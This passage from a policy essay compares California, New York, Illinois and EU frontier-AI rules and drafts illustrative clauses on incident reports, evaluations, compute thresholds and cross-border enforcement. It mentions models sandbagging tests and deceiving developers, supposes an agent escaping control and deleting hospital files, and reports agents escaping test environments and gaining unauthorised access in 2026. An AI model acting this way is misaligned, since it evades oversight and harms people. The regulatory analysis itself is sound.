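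Even if every condition held, the clause would be triggered only by parliaments' public acts, such as a repeal published in the official gazette. If B kept the statute but its regulator stopped asking how much computing power developers were using, the law in A would remain in force and A's developers would go on obeying it. B would then have its score of 4. The drafters could let a minister in A suspend the limit on finding that B was not enforcing it, but the minister would need evidence from inside B's data centres, and a minister who wanted to be rid of the limit could falsely claim to have some. Reliably establishing whether B was enforcing the limit would require inspections that B can refuse unless it has agreed to a treaty.

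## Whether training, evaluation and incident rules can be drafted as a model text

The 1996 Model Law used functional equivalence to adjust paper requirements that every country already had. Most countries do not require anyone to report an AI incident, test a frontier model or announce a training run, so the drafters of a model text on frontier AI would first have to agree on what each duty would be for.

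Two parts of the 1996 Model Law's method still help. Drafters can define a duty by its purpose and leave the technique open. A state can then accept a report or test that a developer prepared for another state if it serves that purpose, much as a court accepts an email in place of a letter.

Agreeing on the purpose of incident reports takes some care. An authority that wants to stop ongoing harm needs a few facts quickly. If it wants everyone to learn from the mistake, it needs a full account of the causes, which may take the developer weeks to establish.

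California and New York already state the purpose of incident reports differently, although New York copied most of California's text. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) finds that reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. The matching sentence in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) says only "monitor effectively". Yet New York requires the report sooner. Neither finding would do much to help an official elsewhere decide whether a Californian report served New York's purpose.

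### Thresholds and deadlines in four laws

The table compares the three American state laws with the EU's rules. The EU's computation figure comes from the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the current text of that article of the AI Act. The deadlines come from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

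| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25, as a presumption |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same | None |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same | No such line; one death can be a serious incident |
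| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who can change the computation figure | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature | European Commission |

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations covered about six times as many models in May 2026 as the American threshold of 10^26. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was then tracking three models above the American threshold (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between the two.

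The true numbers are probably higher, and they will have risen since May. Many developers don't publish how much computation they use, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch's top three included nothing from Anthropic, though concern about its Mythos model had led the White House that April to consider reviewing models before release. CSIS infers from the count that California's law would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI. But the law's coverage depends on how much computation a developer actually used, which the developer knows even if Epoch does not.

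Under all three state laws, every developer that passes the threshold of 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. But the acts provide fines only for developers that also pass the revenue test. Suppose a new company raised $10 billion and trained a model far above the threshold, but had not yet sold anything. It would have to report a critical safety incident, but it would face no fine under these acts for failing to report one.

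The 50-casualty threshold applies only to some kinds of incident. If a model gave expert help with a poison that killed ten people, its developer would probably not have to report it in any of the three states, because the harm is too small to count as a catastrophe. In the EU, a developer that follows the Code would have ten days to report it. But if even one person were injured because the developer had lost control of the model, all three states would require a report. The figure of 50 was negotiated. An earlier version of California's bill set it at 100 deaths, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

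CSIS gives the Illinois deadline as 15 days, but the act the Illinois General Assembly passed sets it at 72 hours, as the Future of Privacy Forum reports. The period starts when the developer learns enough facts to establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

The starting point of a reporting period matters almost as much as its length. If a developer's engineers see strong signs on 1 March that a model has escaped its controls and injured somebody, and an internal investigation confirms it on 12 March, the Illinois report is due on 4 March. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, and if a court takes that to mean the confirmation, the report is due on 27 March. The due dates would then be 23 days apart, although the periods themselves differ by only 12 days.

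### A clause on incidents

The obvious source for a shared definition is the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harms it listed were harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. It called an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an AI hazard. In 2025 it added a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident.

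These definitions cover every kind of AI, including a hiring program that treats women unfairly, so a text on frontier models would have to narrow them. The clause below is an attempt to do that. It and the two later clauses are illustrations that no official body has proposed. Italic words in round brackets mark blanks for the enacting state to fill in.

> *Illustration 1: incidents*
>
> (1) A serious incident is an event in which a frontier model, or the theft of one, leads or could plausibly lead to a death, a serious injury, a serious disruption of essential services, or property damage above (*amount*).
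>
> (2) The developer shall report a serious incident to (*authority*) within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe it has occurred. The report shall give the date, the model, what happened, the known harm and the developer's response.
>
> (3) A report made under another state's law satisfies paragraph (2) if it contains this information and the developer sends a copy to (*authority*) within the same 72 hours.

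The clause fixes the kinds of harm, the deadline, when the deadline starts to run, and the five facts in the report. It leaves the authority and the amount of property damage blank, because countries differ in their institutions and wealth. A developer would have to report that thieves had copied a frontier model even if nobody had yet been harmed. None of the three American laws requires this.

Paragraph (3) also goes further than those laws, none of which accepts a report prepared for another state or a foreign government. All three let a developer follow a federal rule instead of the state's own if officials find the federal reporting requirements "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. New York also requires the developer to send the state's own office a copy of the federal report at the same time, and Illustration 1 borrows that idea.

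The phrase "substantially equivalent" is hard to apply. The federal discussion draft, which the Future of Privacy Forum compared with the state laws, would give developers 15 days to report an incident. California's officials could easily call that equivalent to their own 15 days, but it is five times the limit in New York and Illinois. The draft is stricter than the state laws because it covers incidents that have hurt nobody, and laxer because it leaves out models that deceive their developers. Officials in the three states could each reach a different answer on whether the first difference makes up for the second. They may never need to decide, since the draft would also suspend state laws on model development for three years.

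Illustration 1 avoids much of this because officials compare a report with a list rather than one country's legal system with another's. Similarly, under the 1996 Model Law, a court decides whether a particular message served the purpose of a signature and does not have to rule on email in general.

Two states could enact the clause and still have different rules. If state A fills in $1 million and state B fills in $1 billion, an AI agent's theft of $40 million from a bank counts as a serious incident only in A. The states could also interpret "plausibly" differently. A's regulator might expect a report every time somebody tricks a model into explaining how to make a toxin, while B's might decide that such an answer could plausibly lead to a death only if a capable person asked for it. A might then receive 400 reports a year and B a dozen, but the difference wouldn't show that models behave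 worse in A.

Drafters could limit this problem by setting separate rules for events that harmed nobody. Under the EU's Code, developers report near misses only as part of the wider patterns they have noticed around a serious incident. The three state laws require large developers to send the authorities a summary of certain risk assessments about every three months. Developers could list near misses in a similar summary and use the 72-hour report only for actual harm and thefts.

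The OECD's 29 criteria are also far too many for a report due in three days. The EU's Code deals with this by having developers report in stages. A developer first supplies seven items, including the chain of events and the harm, then updates them at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it sends a final report with an analysis of the root cause. The American laws have only the first stage, a "short and plain statement" that the developer may amend later. A model text could keep the five facts for the first report, so that the authority can respond, and recommend the OECD's list for the final report, so that it can learn from the incident.

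Some of the necessary drafting would have to stay outside the model text. Developers will leave detail out of their reports if journalists and competitors can obtain them, so all three states exempt the reports from their laws on public access to documents. Illinois did this by adding a line to a long list of exemptions that already covered records such as library records and firearm permits. The drafters of a model text cannot know where every country keeps such a list, so they can only add a note asking legislators to find it. A country that overlooks the note will get less detailed reports, even with the same reporting clause.

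California's act has two inconsistent definitions of a critical safety incident, a mistake that even careful legislators can make. In the main part, the theft of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, while in the part on whistleblowers it also counts if it results in damage to property. A single tested definition would have prevented this mistake, and is probably the most useful thing a model text on incidents could offer.

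### A clause on evaluations

The state laws offer much less to build on here. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any specific test, which leaves open how much testing a developer must do. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee similarly noted that California's bill prescribes no particular standards for disclosures. Illinois requires audits, but the auditors do not have to test the model themselves.

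The EU's Code is more helpful. Developers that sign it promise evaluations with three qualities. Internal validity means the result is accurate in the test itself, for example because the evaluators used large enough samples and kept the test questions out of the training data. External validity means the result is a good guide to what the model does outside the test. Reproducibility means other researchers can get consistent results with the same data and methods.

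Evaluators must also practise elicitation, which means trying to draw out everything the model can do. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still be able to give detailed information about them, and a model that detects a test may deliberately do badly. Under the Code, evaluators should therefore match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model and, where appropriate, test a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is no riskier than one already judged acceptable, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified.

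> *Illustration 2: evaluations*
>
> (1) Before offering a frontier model to the public, the developer shall give (*authority*) the results of an evaluation of whether the model can (*list of dangerous abilities*).
>
> (2) An evaluation made for another state's authority satisfies paragraph (1) if it covered the same abilities, made a thorough effort to draw out the model's full abilities, involved evaluators independent of the developer, and left records that would let others repeat it.
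>
> (3) If (*authority*) rejects such an evaluation, it shall give written reasons within (*number*) days.

The four conditions in paragraph (2) are fixed. They serve the same function as the conditions for an electronic signature in the 1996 text, because they describe what a good evaluation achieves without naming a test. A list of named tests would be out of date within a year or so, as models became able to pass them.

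The first blank is the most likely to cause trouble. If A lists biological weapons and cyberattacks, and B follows the EU's Code and adds loss of control and large-scale manipulation, an evaluation made for A covers only two of B's four risks. B could accept that evaluation for those two and ask for tests on the others, so the developer would not have to repeat the tests done for A. It would be sensible for the model text to allow this expressly.

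A disagreement about thoroughness would be harder to settle. In the earlier example, one regulator spends six weeks trying to get dangerous answers out of a model, and another accepts a two-day automated run. Under paragraph (2), the first could reject the second's evaluation as too superficial. The second could reply that its run used the latest methods, and that 20 days is only an example in a voluntary European code. Neither would be obviously wrong. The requirement that a signature be "as reliable as was appropriate" raises the same problem, but there a court can ask what furniture makers usually accept, whereas regulators have little settled custom to consult.

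Evaluations also become outdated faster than signatures do. Evaluators who retest a model eight months later, with better prompts and tools, may find abilities they missed the first time. The developer may also have changed the model since the first test. A state that accepts a foreign evaluation would want to know its date and the exact version tested, so a fuller draft would add both to the conditions.

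Countries have solved a similar problem for chemicals. A 1981 OECD decision requires members to accept safety data from tests in another member country if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice. National inspectors check the laboratories. A company can therefore use one toxicity study on rats in dozens of countries. But the OECD agreed on the test methods first, the inspections give each government a reason to trust the others' laboratories, and the decision is binding. Evaluators of frontier models do not yet have comparable methods or inspections, and a model law would not bind anyone.

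Illustration 2 would therefore do little on its own. Its main value might be paragraph (3), which requires an authority to explain in writing why it rejected a foreign evaluation. These explanations would form a record, which other authorities could read, of what counts as good enough. But the record would take several years to build, and some reasons would have to stay secret because they describe how to make a model dangerous.

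### A clause on training

The definition of covered training is the easiest part of the three clauses to write, because three states already share most of it.

> *Illustration 3: training*
>
> (1) Covered training is training that the developer expects to bring the total computation used for a model, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, above 10^26 operations.
>
> (2) (*Authority*) may change this figure, and may name a model below it whose abilities match those of models above it.
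>
> (3) At least (*number*) days before covered training begins, the developer shall notify (*authority*) and (*any further duty*).

Fine-tuning trains a model further, usually on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning trains it further by rewarding good results. Developers use both heavily, so a count that left them out would miss much of the computation. A developer that used 7 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would reach a total of 1.1 × 10^26, just over the 10^26 threshold.

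The word "expects" is included because of a small change in Illinois's definition of a frontier developer. In California and New York, a company is a frontier developer once it has started training a model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computation. Illinois's drafters cut the words about intention. A developer there could argue that the law does not apply until its training run has passed 10^26 operations, which may be months after the start. This hardly matters for a duty to publish a report at release, but a duty to give advance notice would be useless if it did not cover developers who intend to pass the threshold.

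The same cut also makes it unclear whether a start-up that downloads another company's enormous model and adjusts it slightly is a frontier developer. In California it is not, because the company itself must have used or planned to use the computation. Illinois's shorter wording, read literally, might include the start-up, since the total for the adjusted model includes the original training run. Probably no regulator would read it that way, but a lawyer advising the start-up would have to mention the possibility.

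Countries that enact Illustration 3 with the same threshold can still disagree about what to count. Developers increasingly use one model to write practice problems for the next. A company might spend 8 × 10^25 operations on training and another 4 × 10^25 on producing the problems. A regulator that counts only the training would find the run below the threshold, while one that counts both would get 1.2 × 10^26 and apply the law. The three state laws do not mention computation spent on producing data. A model text could settle this in a sentence, but other doubtful cases would soon arise, so an official commentary with worked calculations would be useful.

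Paragraph (2) also has a defect. An authority can judge a model's abilities only after a developer has trained it, which is too late for advance notice of training. Naming smaller models makes sense for incident reports and evaluations, because developers can still meet those duties after a model is named. The training rule must use only a numerical threshold, so that developers can work out before a run whether it applies.

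The larger difficulty is the last blank. State A might leave it empty, so that its developers only have to send a notice, while State B might require its developers to wait for permission. Both countries would be listed as having enacted the model text, but their developers would face very different rules. The drafters could replace the blank with a fixed duty, but legislatures that disliked it would delete it, as New York deleted its ban on releasing risky models. Even if every country kept the duty, each would still gain by applying it more loosely than its rivals. Illustration 3 cannot set a common limit, but it can give governments common terms for notices of training and perhaps a definition for a future treaty to use.

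### When the numbers go out of date

The Model Law's drafters avoided numbers in 1996, and their text has aged fairly well as a result. Rules on frontier AI need at least one number, such as a threshold for the size of training runs. If the largest runs grow fourfold each year, a threshold set at the size of the largest run will be only a sixteenth the size of the largest run two years later, and will cover many models that are no longer near the frontier. The threshold may also miss dangerous models, because better methods may let a developer build one with a training run well below it.

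In a statement published with the EU's safety chapter in July 2025, the experts who led its drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the rules. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to use its power to change it.

The Commission can do this by a delegated act, a regulation that adjusts details of a law without a new vote on the law itself. A review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on an internal note. But on 27 July 2026, a year after the warning, article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25.

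A developer above the EU threshold can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The American states have no such procedure. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that is as capable as the large ones. The rule is meant to catch the most capable models, so capability is the real test and the threshold is a convenient first estimate. UNCITRAL did something similar for signatures when it let authorities designate certain methods as presumptively reliable. A model text on frontier AI should probably copy this approach for evaluations and incident reports, although each contested case will require time and expertise that regulators in small countries may not have.

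American legislators have kept control of the computation threshold. An earlier version of California's bill would have let the Attorney General redefine a "large developer" by regulation, according to the California State Assembly (2025). Under the final law, the Department of Technology only advises the legislature. New York's regulator may issue rules to implement the act, but the section that grants this power does not mention the threshold. The New York regulator and the Illinois emergency agency will recommend updates in annual reports, which begin in 2028 and 2029.

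This caution is reasonable, because an authority that can lower a threshold to cover a dangerous model can also raise it, under private pressure from industry, until it covers none. Drafters could let the authority lower the threshold by order but require a vote of the legislature to raise it. The EU's experience suggests also setting a date by which the authority must either change the threshold or explain why it has kept it.

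Other kinds of threshold also have faults. A previous version of New York's law, and California's vetoed SB 1047, combined 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million. But as chips improve, the same money buys more computation, so a cost threshold allows more operations over time. A rule could instead cover any model trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest one in existence. That would keep pace without amendment, but a developer starting a run would have to know how much computation its rivals were using in secret. California's act tells the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that developers can apply before they begin and that outsiders can verify, and a relative threshold meets neither criterion.

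If ten countries enact a model text and only some of them update it, the effect depends on the direction of the change. Suppose all ten set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the sponsor later recommends 10^27 because models at the old level have turned out to be harmless. If six countries follow, a developer with a model of 3 × 10^26 operations still owes reports and evaluations in the other four. If it sells the model in all ten, the update saves it little work, because it still has to keep nearly the whole procedure running for those four.

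A reduction spreads more easily. If six countries lower the figure to 10^25, a developer with a model of 5 × 10^25 operations must evaluate it before selling it in those countries. The other four get a safer product without changing their own laws, and under a clause like Illustration 2 they could ask for the same results if they later lowered their figure too. For rules attached to selling a model, the lowest threshold among the important markets therefore tends to become the one that applies in practice.

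Training rules are different because a developer can choose where to train. If six countries lower their figure and four do not, a company that wants to avoid giving notice can rent a data centre in one of the four. As more countries update their figure, the others may attract more business by keeping the old one. A model text cannot solve this problem, but it can make updating so easy that countries have no excuse for falling behind.

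The easiest method would be for each statute to refer to the sponsor's current figure "as amended from time to time", so that the figure changed in all ten countries on the same day. Many legislatures would refuse, and some constitutions would not let them give a foreign body the power to change domestic law. Under California's milder version, the Department of Technology must take international standards into account when it recommends new definitions, and must align with a federal definition as far as the act's purposes allow. A model text could ask every authority to consider the sponsor's latest figure within, say, six months and to publish its decision.

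Numbering the editions of the model text would also help. Developers could state in each report which edition's definitions they had used, so a regulator still working from the first edition would see that a colleague abroad was counting different AI models. The laws would still differ until the legislature acted, but regulators would know that the two sets of figures were not directly comparable.

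## Which conflicts of laws would remain

Enacting the same model law on frontier AI in every country would not settle which country's statute applies to a given case, a problem lawyers call a conflict of laws. A developer operating in five countries might still owe five reports about one incident, and pay five fines if the reports were late.

### Who may regulate, whose law applies and who will enforce it

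There are three separate legal questions: whether a state may regulate a developer, which country's law a court uses in a dispute between the developer and a customer, and whether one state will help enforce another's order.

International law often lets several states regulate the same event. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight people died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, and an international court ruled the next year that it could, because the collision's effects occurred on a Turkish ship. France could have prosecuted him too. But the court also said that a state may not exercise its power in another's territory without permission. A government can therefore write rules for a foreign AI developer far more easily than it can send inspectors to the developer's offices. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers anyone who puts a general-purpose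 model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

Traders can largely choose in advance which law governs their contract. Suppose the hotel that ordered chairs is in Spain and the furniture maker is in Poland. If they choose Polish law, courts in both countries will normally respect the choice under the EU's Rome I Regulation of 2008. But if Spain requires hotel furniture to resist fire, a Spanish inspector will enforce that requirement even though Polish law governs the contract.

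Article 9 of Rome I calls rules like this overriding mandatory provisions. A country regards them as crucial for safeguarding its public interests and applies them whatever law the parties have chosen. A court can always apply those of its own country. It may also give effect to those of the country where the parties must perform the contract, if those provisions make performance unlawful. If a German company buys access to an AI model under a contract governed by California law, and the EU then orders the developer to withdraw the model, a German court would not make the developer keep providing access.

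A contract has even less control over a duty to report an incident. The developer owes that duty to a regulator, who never agreed to the choice of law, and Rome I does not cover administrative matters.

Courts regularly enforce foreign judgments for private debts, but they seldom enforce foreign taxes, criminal penalties or regulatory fines. In 1955, for instance, Britain's highest court refused to let India claim tax from an English company in liquidation. A regulator's ability to collect a fine therefore depends on what assets or business the offender has in its jurisdiction. When the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million in 2024, Clearview said that it had no place of business in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. A frontier developer with millions of European customers could not ignore a fine so easily, because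 the EU could also order its model off the market.

### The place of business and the server

The 1996 Model Law dealt with a small version of this problem. Suppose the Spanish hotel emails its order to the Polish furniture maker, whose mail provider keeps its server in Finland. Some laws attach consequences to the place where a message arrives. If that place were the server's location, Finnish law might matter to the two firms, even though neither had considered it.

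Article 15 treats a message as sent from the sender's place of business and received at the recipient's, wherever their computers are. If a party has several places of business, the one most closely related to the transaction counts. If it has none, its habitual residence counts. The parties can agree on a different rule.

The article determines only the place, and a court then applies its own country's rules to decide which law governs. The Model Law contains no general rule on that choice, and according to the Guide, questions of administrative, contract, criminal and procedural law remain subject to the statutes that already deal with them.

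A similar rule could be useful for training. If a statute located a training run where the chips are, a developer could escape it by renting chips abroad. Locating the run where the people who direct it work would make escape much harder, because the developer would have to move its researchers. But the researchers' country cannot count chips held abroad or cut off their electricity, so requiring notice in both places would be safer.

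A trained model's location is a poor basis for deciding which law applies. Copies may be in dozens of data centres at once, and a developer that has published a model for download cannot know where they all are. It makes more sense to apply the law of the place where the developer offers the model, as the EU does.

A single AI incident can be tied to several places. An agent might start on a server in Oregon, break into a hospital network in Brazil and cause injuries there, while the engineers who lost control of it are in San Francisco. A rule that placed the incident at the developer's place of business would give everyone the same answer, but Brazil would be unlikely to accept that the incident happened in California and was California's to handle. Article 15 was easy to accept because both traders benefit from having one agreed place, and it usually matters little to either of them which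 place it is. It matters much more to a government whose citizens have been hurt.

### One incident and four reporting duties

A hypothetical developer has its headquarters in California and sales of $4 billion a year. It trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in a rented data centre in Canada and sells access to Europeans through an Irish subsidiary. At noon on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers establish that an agent running on the model has escaped the company's control and is deleting files in hospital networks. Patients in Chicago and New York have suffered injuries, and a patient in Dublin has died. Others will remain in danger until the agent is stopped.

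Assume that the developer follows the EU's Code of Practice, that Canada has no reporting law of its own, and that everyone counts from noon on 1 March. The developer then has these deadlines:

| Due by | Recipient | What the developer must send |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Appropriate authorities under the California, New York and Illinois laws | Warning of an imminent risk to life |
| 4 March | New York and Illinois | Incident report |
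| 11 March | EU AI Office | First report, because of the death |
| 16 March | California | Incident report |
| 8 April | EU AI Office | Update, if the first report went in on 11 March |
| 19 May | EU AI Office | Final report, if the developer resolved the incident on 20 March |

The table omits Canada, where the model was trained, because these duties depend on who developed the model, where it is sold and what harm it did. California has the latest deadline of the three states for a full report, although the developer is based there. The first European report could instead be due on 3 March if the hospitals could not restore their files, because the AI Office might then treat the attack as a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure.

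A sensible developer would write one account by 4 March and send it to everybody, but would still have to add the analysis of causes for the AI Office later.

Different rules would determine which law governs the lawsuits. If the Dublin hospital sued the Irish subsidiary for breach of contract, the court would apply the law specified in the contract. The dead patient's family never signed that contract, so an Irish court would decide their claim under another EU regulation, Rome II. It would normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, which is also Ireland. The patient in Chicago could sue the parent company in an American court, which would use its own state's rules to choose the applicable law. None of these cases would change the developer's obligations to the four regulators.

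If the developer ignored the AI Office, the European Commission could fine it and try to collect from its property in Europe, including its shares in the Irish subsidiary. If the developer instead sold directly from California and owned nothing in Europe, an American court would probably not enforce the fine, so the Commission would have to rely mainly on threatening to bar the model.

### The same incident under identical laws

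Suppose that California, New York, Illinois and the EU had all enacted the incident clause in Illustration 1. Every report would be due at noon on 4 March, and the developer could send the same one to each authority. But each authority could still ask its own follow-up questions and give its own orders. New York might tell the developer to shut the agent down at once, while Illinois wanted it kept running in isolation so that investigators could trace what it had done.

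The fines would also add up. Suppose the developer sends its report ten days late and the common maximum is $3 million. Four authorities could fine it $12 million in total, and forty could fine it $120 million. Protections against double punishment would seldom help. In 2019 the US Supreme Court confirmed that a state and the federal government may each prosecute someone for the same conduct, because they are separate sovereigns. No general rule of international law stops two countries from fining a company for the same failure. The total would therefore depend on how many legislatures had enacted the text, when it ought to depend on how bad the failure was. This is a problem even if $12 million, or 0.3% of sales, is perhaps not too much for a company with sales of $4 billion.

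One country's secrecy law, often one unrelated to AI, can forbid a disclosure that another country requires. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A long-standing French statute restricts handing over commercial and technical information as evidence in foreign proceedings. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that American courts could order French companies to produce documents despite that statute. A Chinese developer whose AI agent injured patients in Chicago might likewise commit an offence at home by fully answering questions from the Illinois authorities.

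Different readings of the same words would also remain. The EU's first enforcement case under its rules for the most powerful models depends on whether the AI Act covers a model that breaks out of a test at all, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In summer 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office received its enforcement powers on 2 August and used them within weeks, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

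The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Lawyers who commented on the case say this puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. However, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the attacks affected Hugging Face, a real company. This exception may not apply, because the Act describes real-world testing as something a provider sets up to try out a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these attacks. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act, but a company may send such a notice as a precaution without conceding that it had to.

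On 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. If the dispute reaches the EU's Court of Justice, its answer will apply in all 27 member states. If thirty countries elsewhere copied the exclusion word for word, each would have to answer the question for itself, and no court could make their answers agree.

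### An order to withhold a model and a demand to see it

In June 2026 the American and European governments came close to giving Anthropic incompatible orders. The European Commission had been pressing the company to let EU bodies examine Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if needed. Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to work out terms. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reports that Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a place in the programme through which selected organisations test Mythos.

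On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a version of the same model with stronger safeguards. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

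The order's legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that, under three advisory opinions the department issued between 2009 and 2014, remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to annul the order.

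Most users regained access without waiting for the court to rule. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos, and on 30 June it told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day. No later order reimposing the controls is known, but Noqta, a Tunisian technology site, reports that the department warned in its letter that they could return if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

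The European Commission confirmed on 1 July that ENISA had not received the access it was promised, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that the agency had gained access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after the first selected partners.

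Strictly speaking, US and EU law did not conflict in June, because the AI Office could not yet compel anyone to do anything. Since August, the Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and to fine a provider that refuses. If the US government had issued the same order in September, and the Commission had demanded access to a model on the EU market, Anthropic could not have obeyed both.

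European officials objected to the June order as discriminatory (Bertuzzi, 2026). According to a later analysis published by IAPP, the government wanted to deal with a safety problem, not cut Europe off, and export control, which works by nationality, was probably the only legal tool available. That reading seems more plausible, since Americans lost access too. But it would not much reassure a European regulator because, according to The Next Web (2026), the EU's talks about restoring access had to include the White House.

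Identical AI statutes would not have prevented any of this, because the American order came from export-control law. A model law on frontier AI would not change export controls, and few governments would enact one that required them to give those controls up. Drafters could propose a narrower exemption that lets a foreign safety regulator test a model under agreed security conditions. The exemption of 26 June suggests that officials can write one quickly if they want to.

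### Ways to reduce the overlap

One remedy is to put a single regulator in charge. Under the EU's data protection law, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases, so Ireland handles many complaints about American technology companies. Other national authorities can object to its draft decisions, and a European board settles the dispute. In 2023, the Irish authority's draft decision on Meta's transfers of data to the United States proposed no fine, but the board required one, and the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion.

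Having a lead regulator is much riskier without such a board. In the hospital case, the natural choice would be an American authority, whose government has the most to gain from the developer's success. The Irish family would have to trust that authority to ask hard questions, and would have nobody to appeal to if it did not.

Under mutual recognition, complying with one state's rule counts as complying with another's. Each regulator stays in place but is expected to accept the others' work. Countries can set this up without a treaty. Since 1998, Australia and New Zealand have let most goods that can legally be sold in one country be sold in the other, under a political arrangement that each implements through its own statute. UNCITRAL used the idea in its 2001 model law on electronic signatures, which gives a foreign certificate the same effect as a domestic one if it offers a "substantially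 equivalent level of reliability".

Mutual recognition would suit evaluations and report formats, but it would do little for a state that wants to investigate an injury on its own territory. It also depends on trust that a statute cannot create. Australia and New Zealand already had similar laws and long experience of each other's officials when they adopted it, and they still kept exceptions for goods that worried them.

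A single report is less ambitious and would be easier to arrange. Developers could file it through one portal, which would send it to every authority entitled to see it. The European Commission proposed something similar in November 2025 for incidents that companies must now report separately under several EU laws. In the hospital case, a portal would save the developer a good deal of work and get the facts to California and New York on the same day, but four authorities could still each impose a fine.

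Regulators can defer to one another on fines case by case. In January 2020 Airbus settled bribery investigations for about €3.6 billion with France, Britain and the United States, whose authorities coordinated the penalties. A model text could make this kind of consultation routine. The clause below, like the earlier illustrations, is not an official proposal.

> *Illustration 4: overlapping duties*
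>
> (1) Training takes place both where the computers are and where the people who direct it work.
>
> (2) Before imposing a penalty, (*authority*) shall consult any foreign authority investigating the same failure, and shall deduct from the penalty what the developer has already paid there for that failure.
>
> (3) If foreign law forbids the developer to disclose something that this law requires, the developer shall report everything else on time and, where it lawfully can, identify the foreign law.

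Under paragraph (2), the four late-reporting fines of $3 million each would total $3 million. A friendly home regulator could not shield the developer with a token fine, because the next authority would deduct only the amount paid. The authority that acts first would benefit because it keeps the money, and a finance ministry might dislike the rule for that reason.

Paragraph (3) would not have resolved the conflict for Anthropic between one government's order to withhold a model and another's order to hand it over. Under it, the second regulator would at least learn why information was missing, so the two governments could negotiate. Some secrecy orders forbid the recipient to reveal that they exist, and in those cases the regulator would not learn the reason.

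These remedies work only between states that have adopted them. If Illinois enacts the deduction rule and New York does not, New York can ignore what the developer has paid in Illinois. A state could limit the deduction to developers whose other regulators also grant it, which would give New York's companies a reason to ask their state to adopt the rule.

### When a federal legislature can settle the matter

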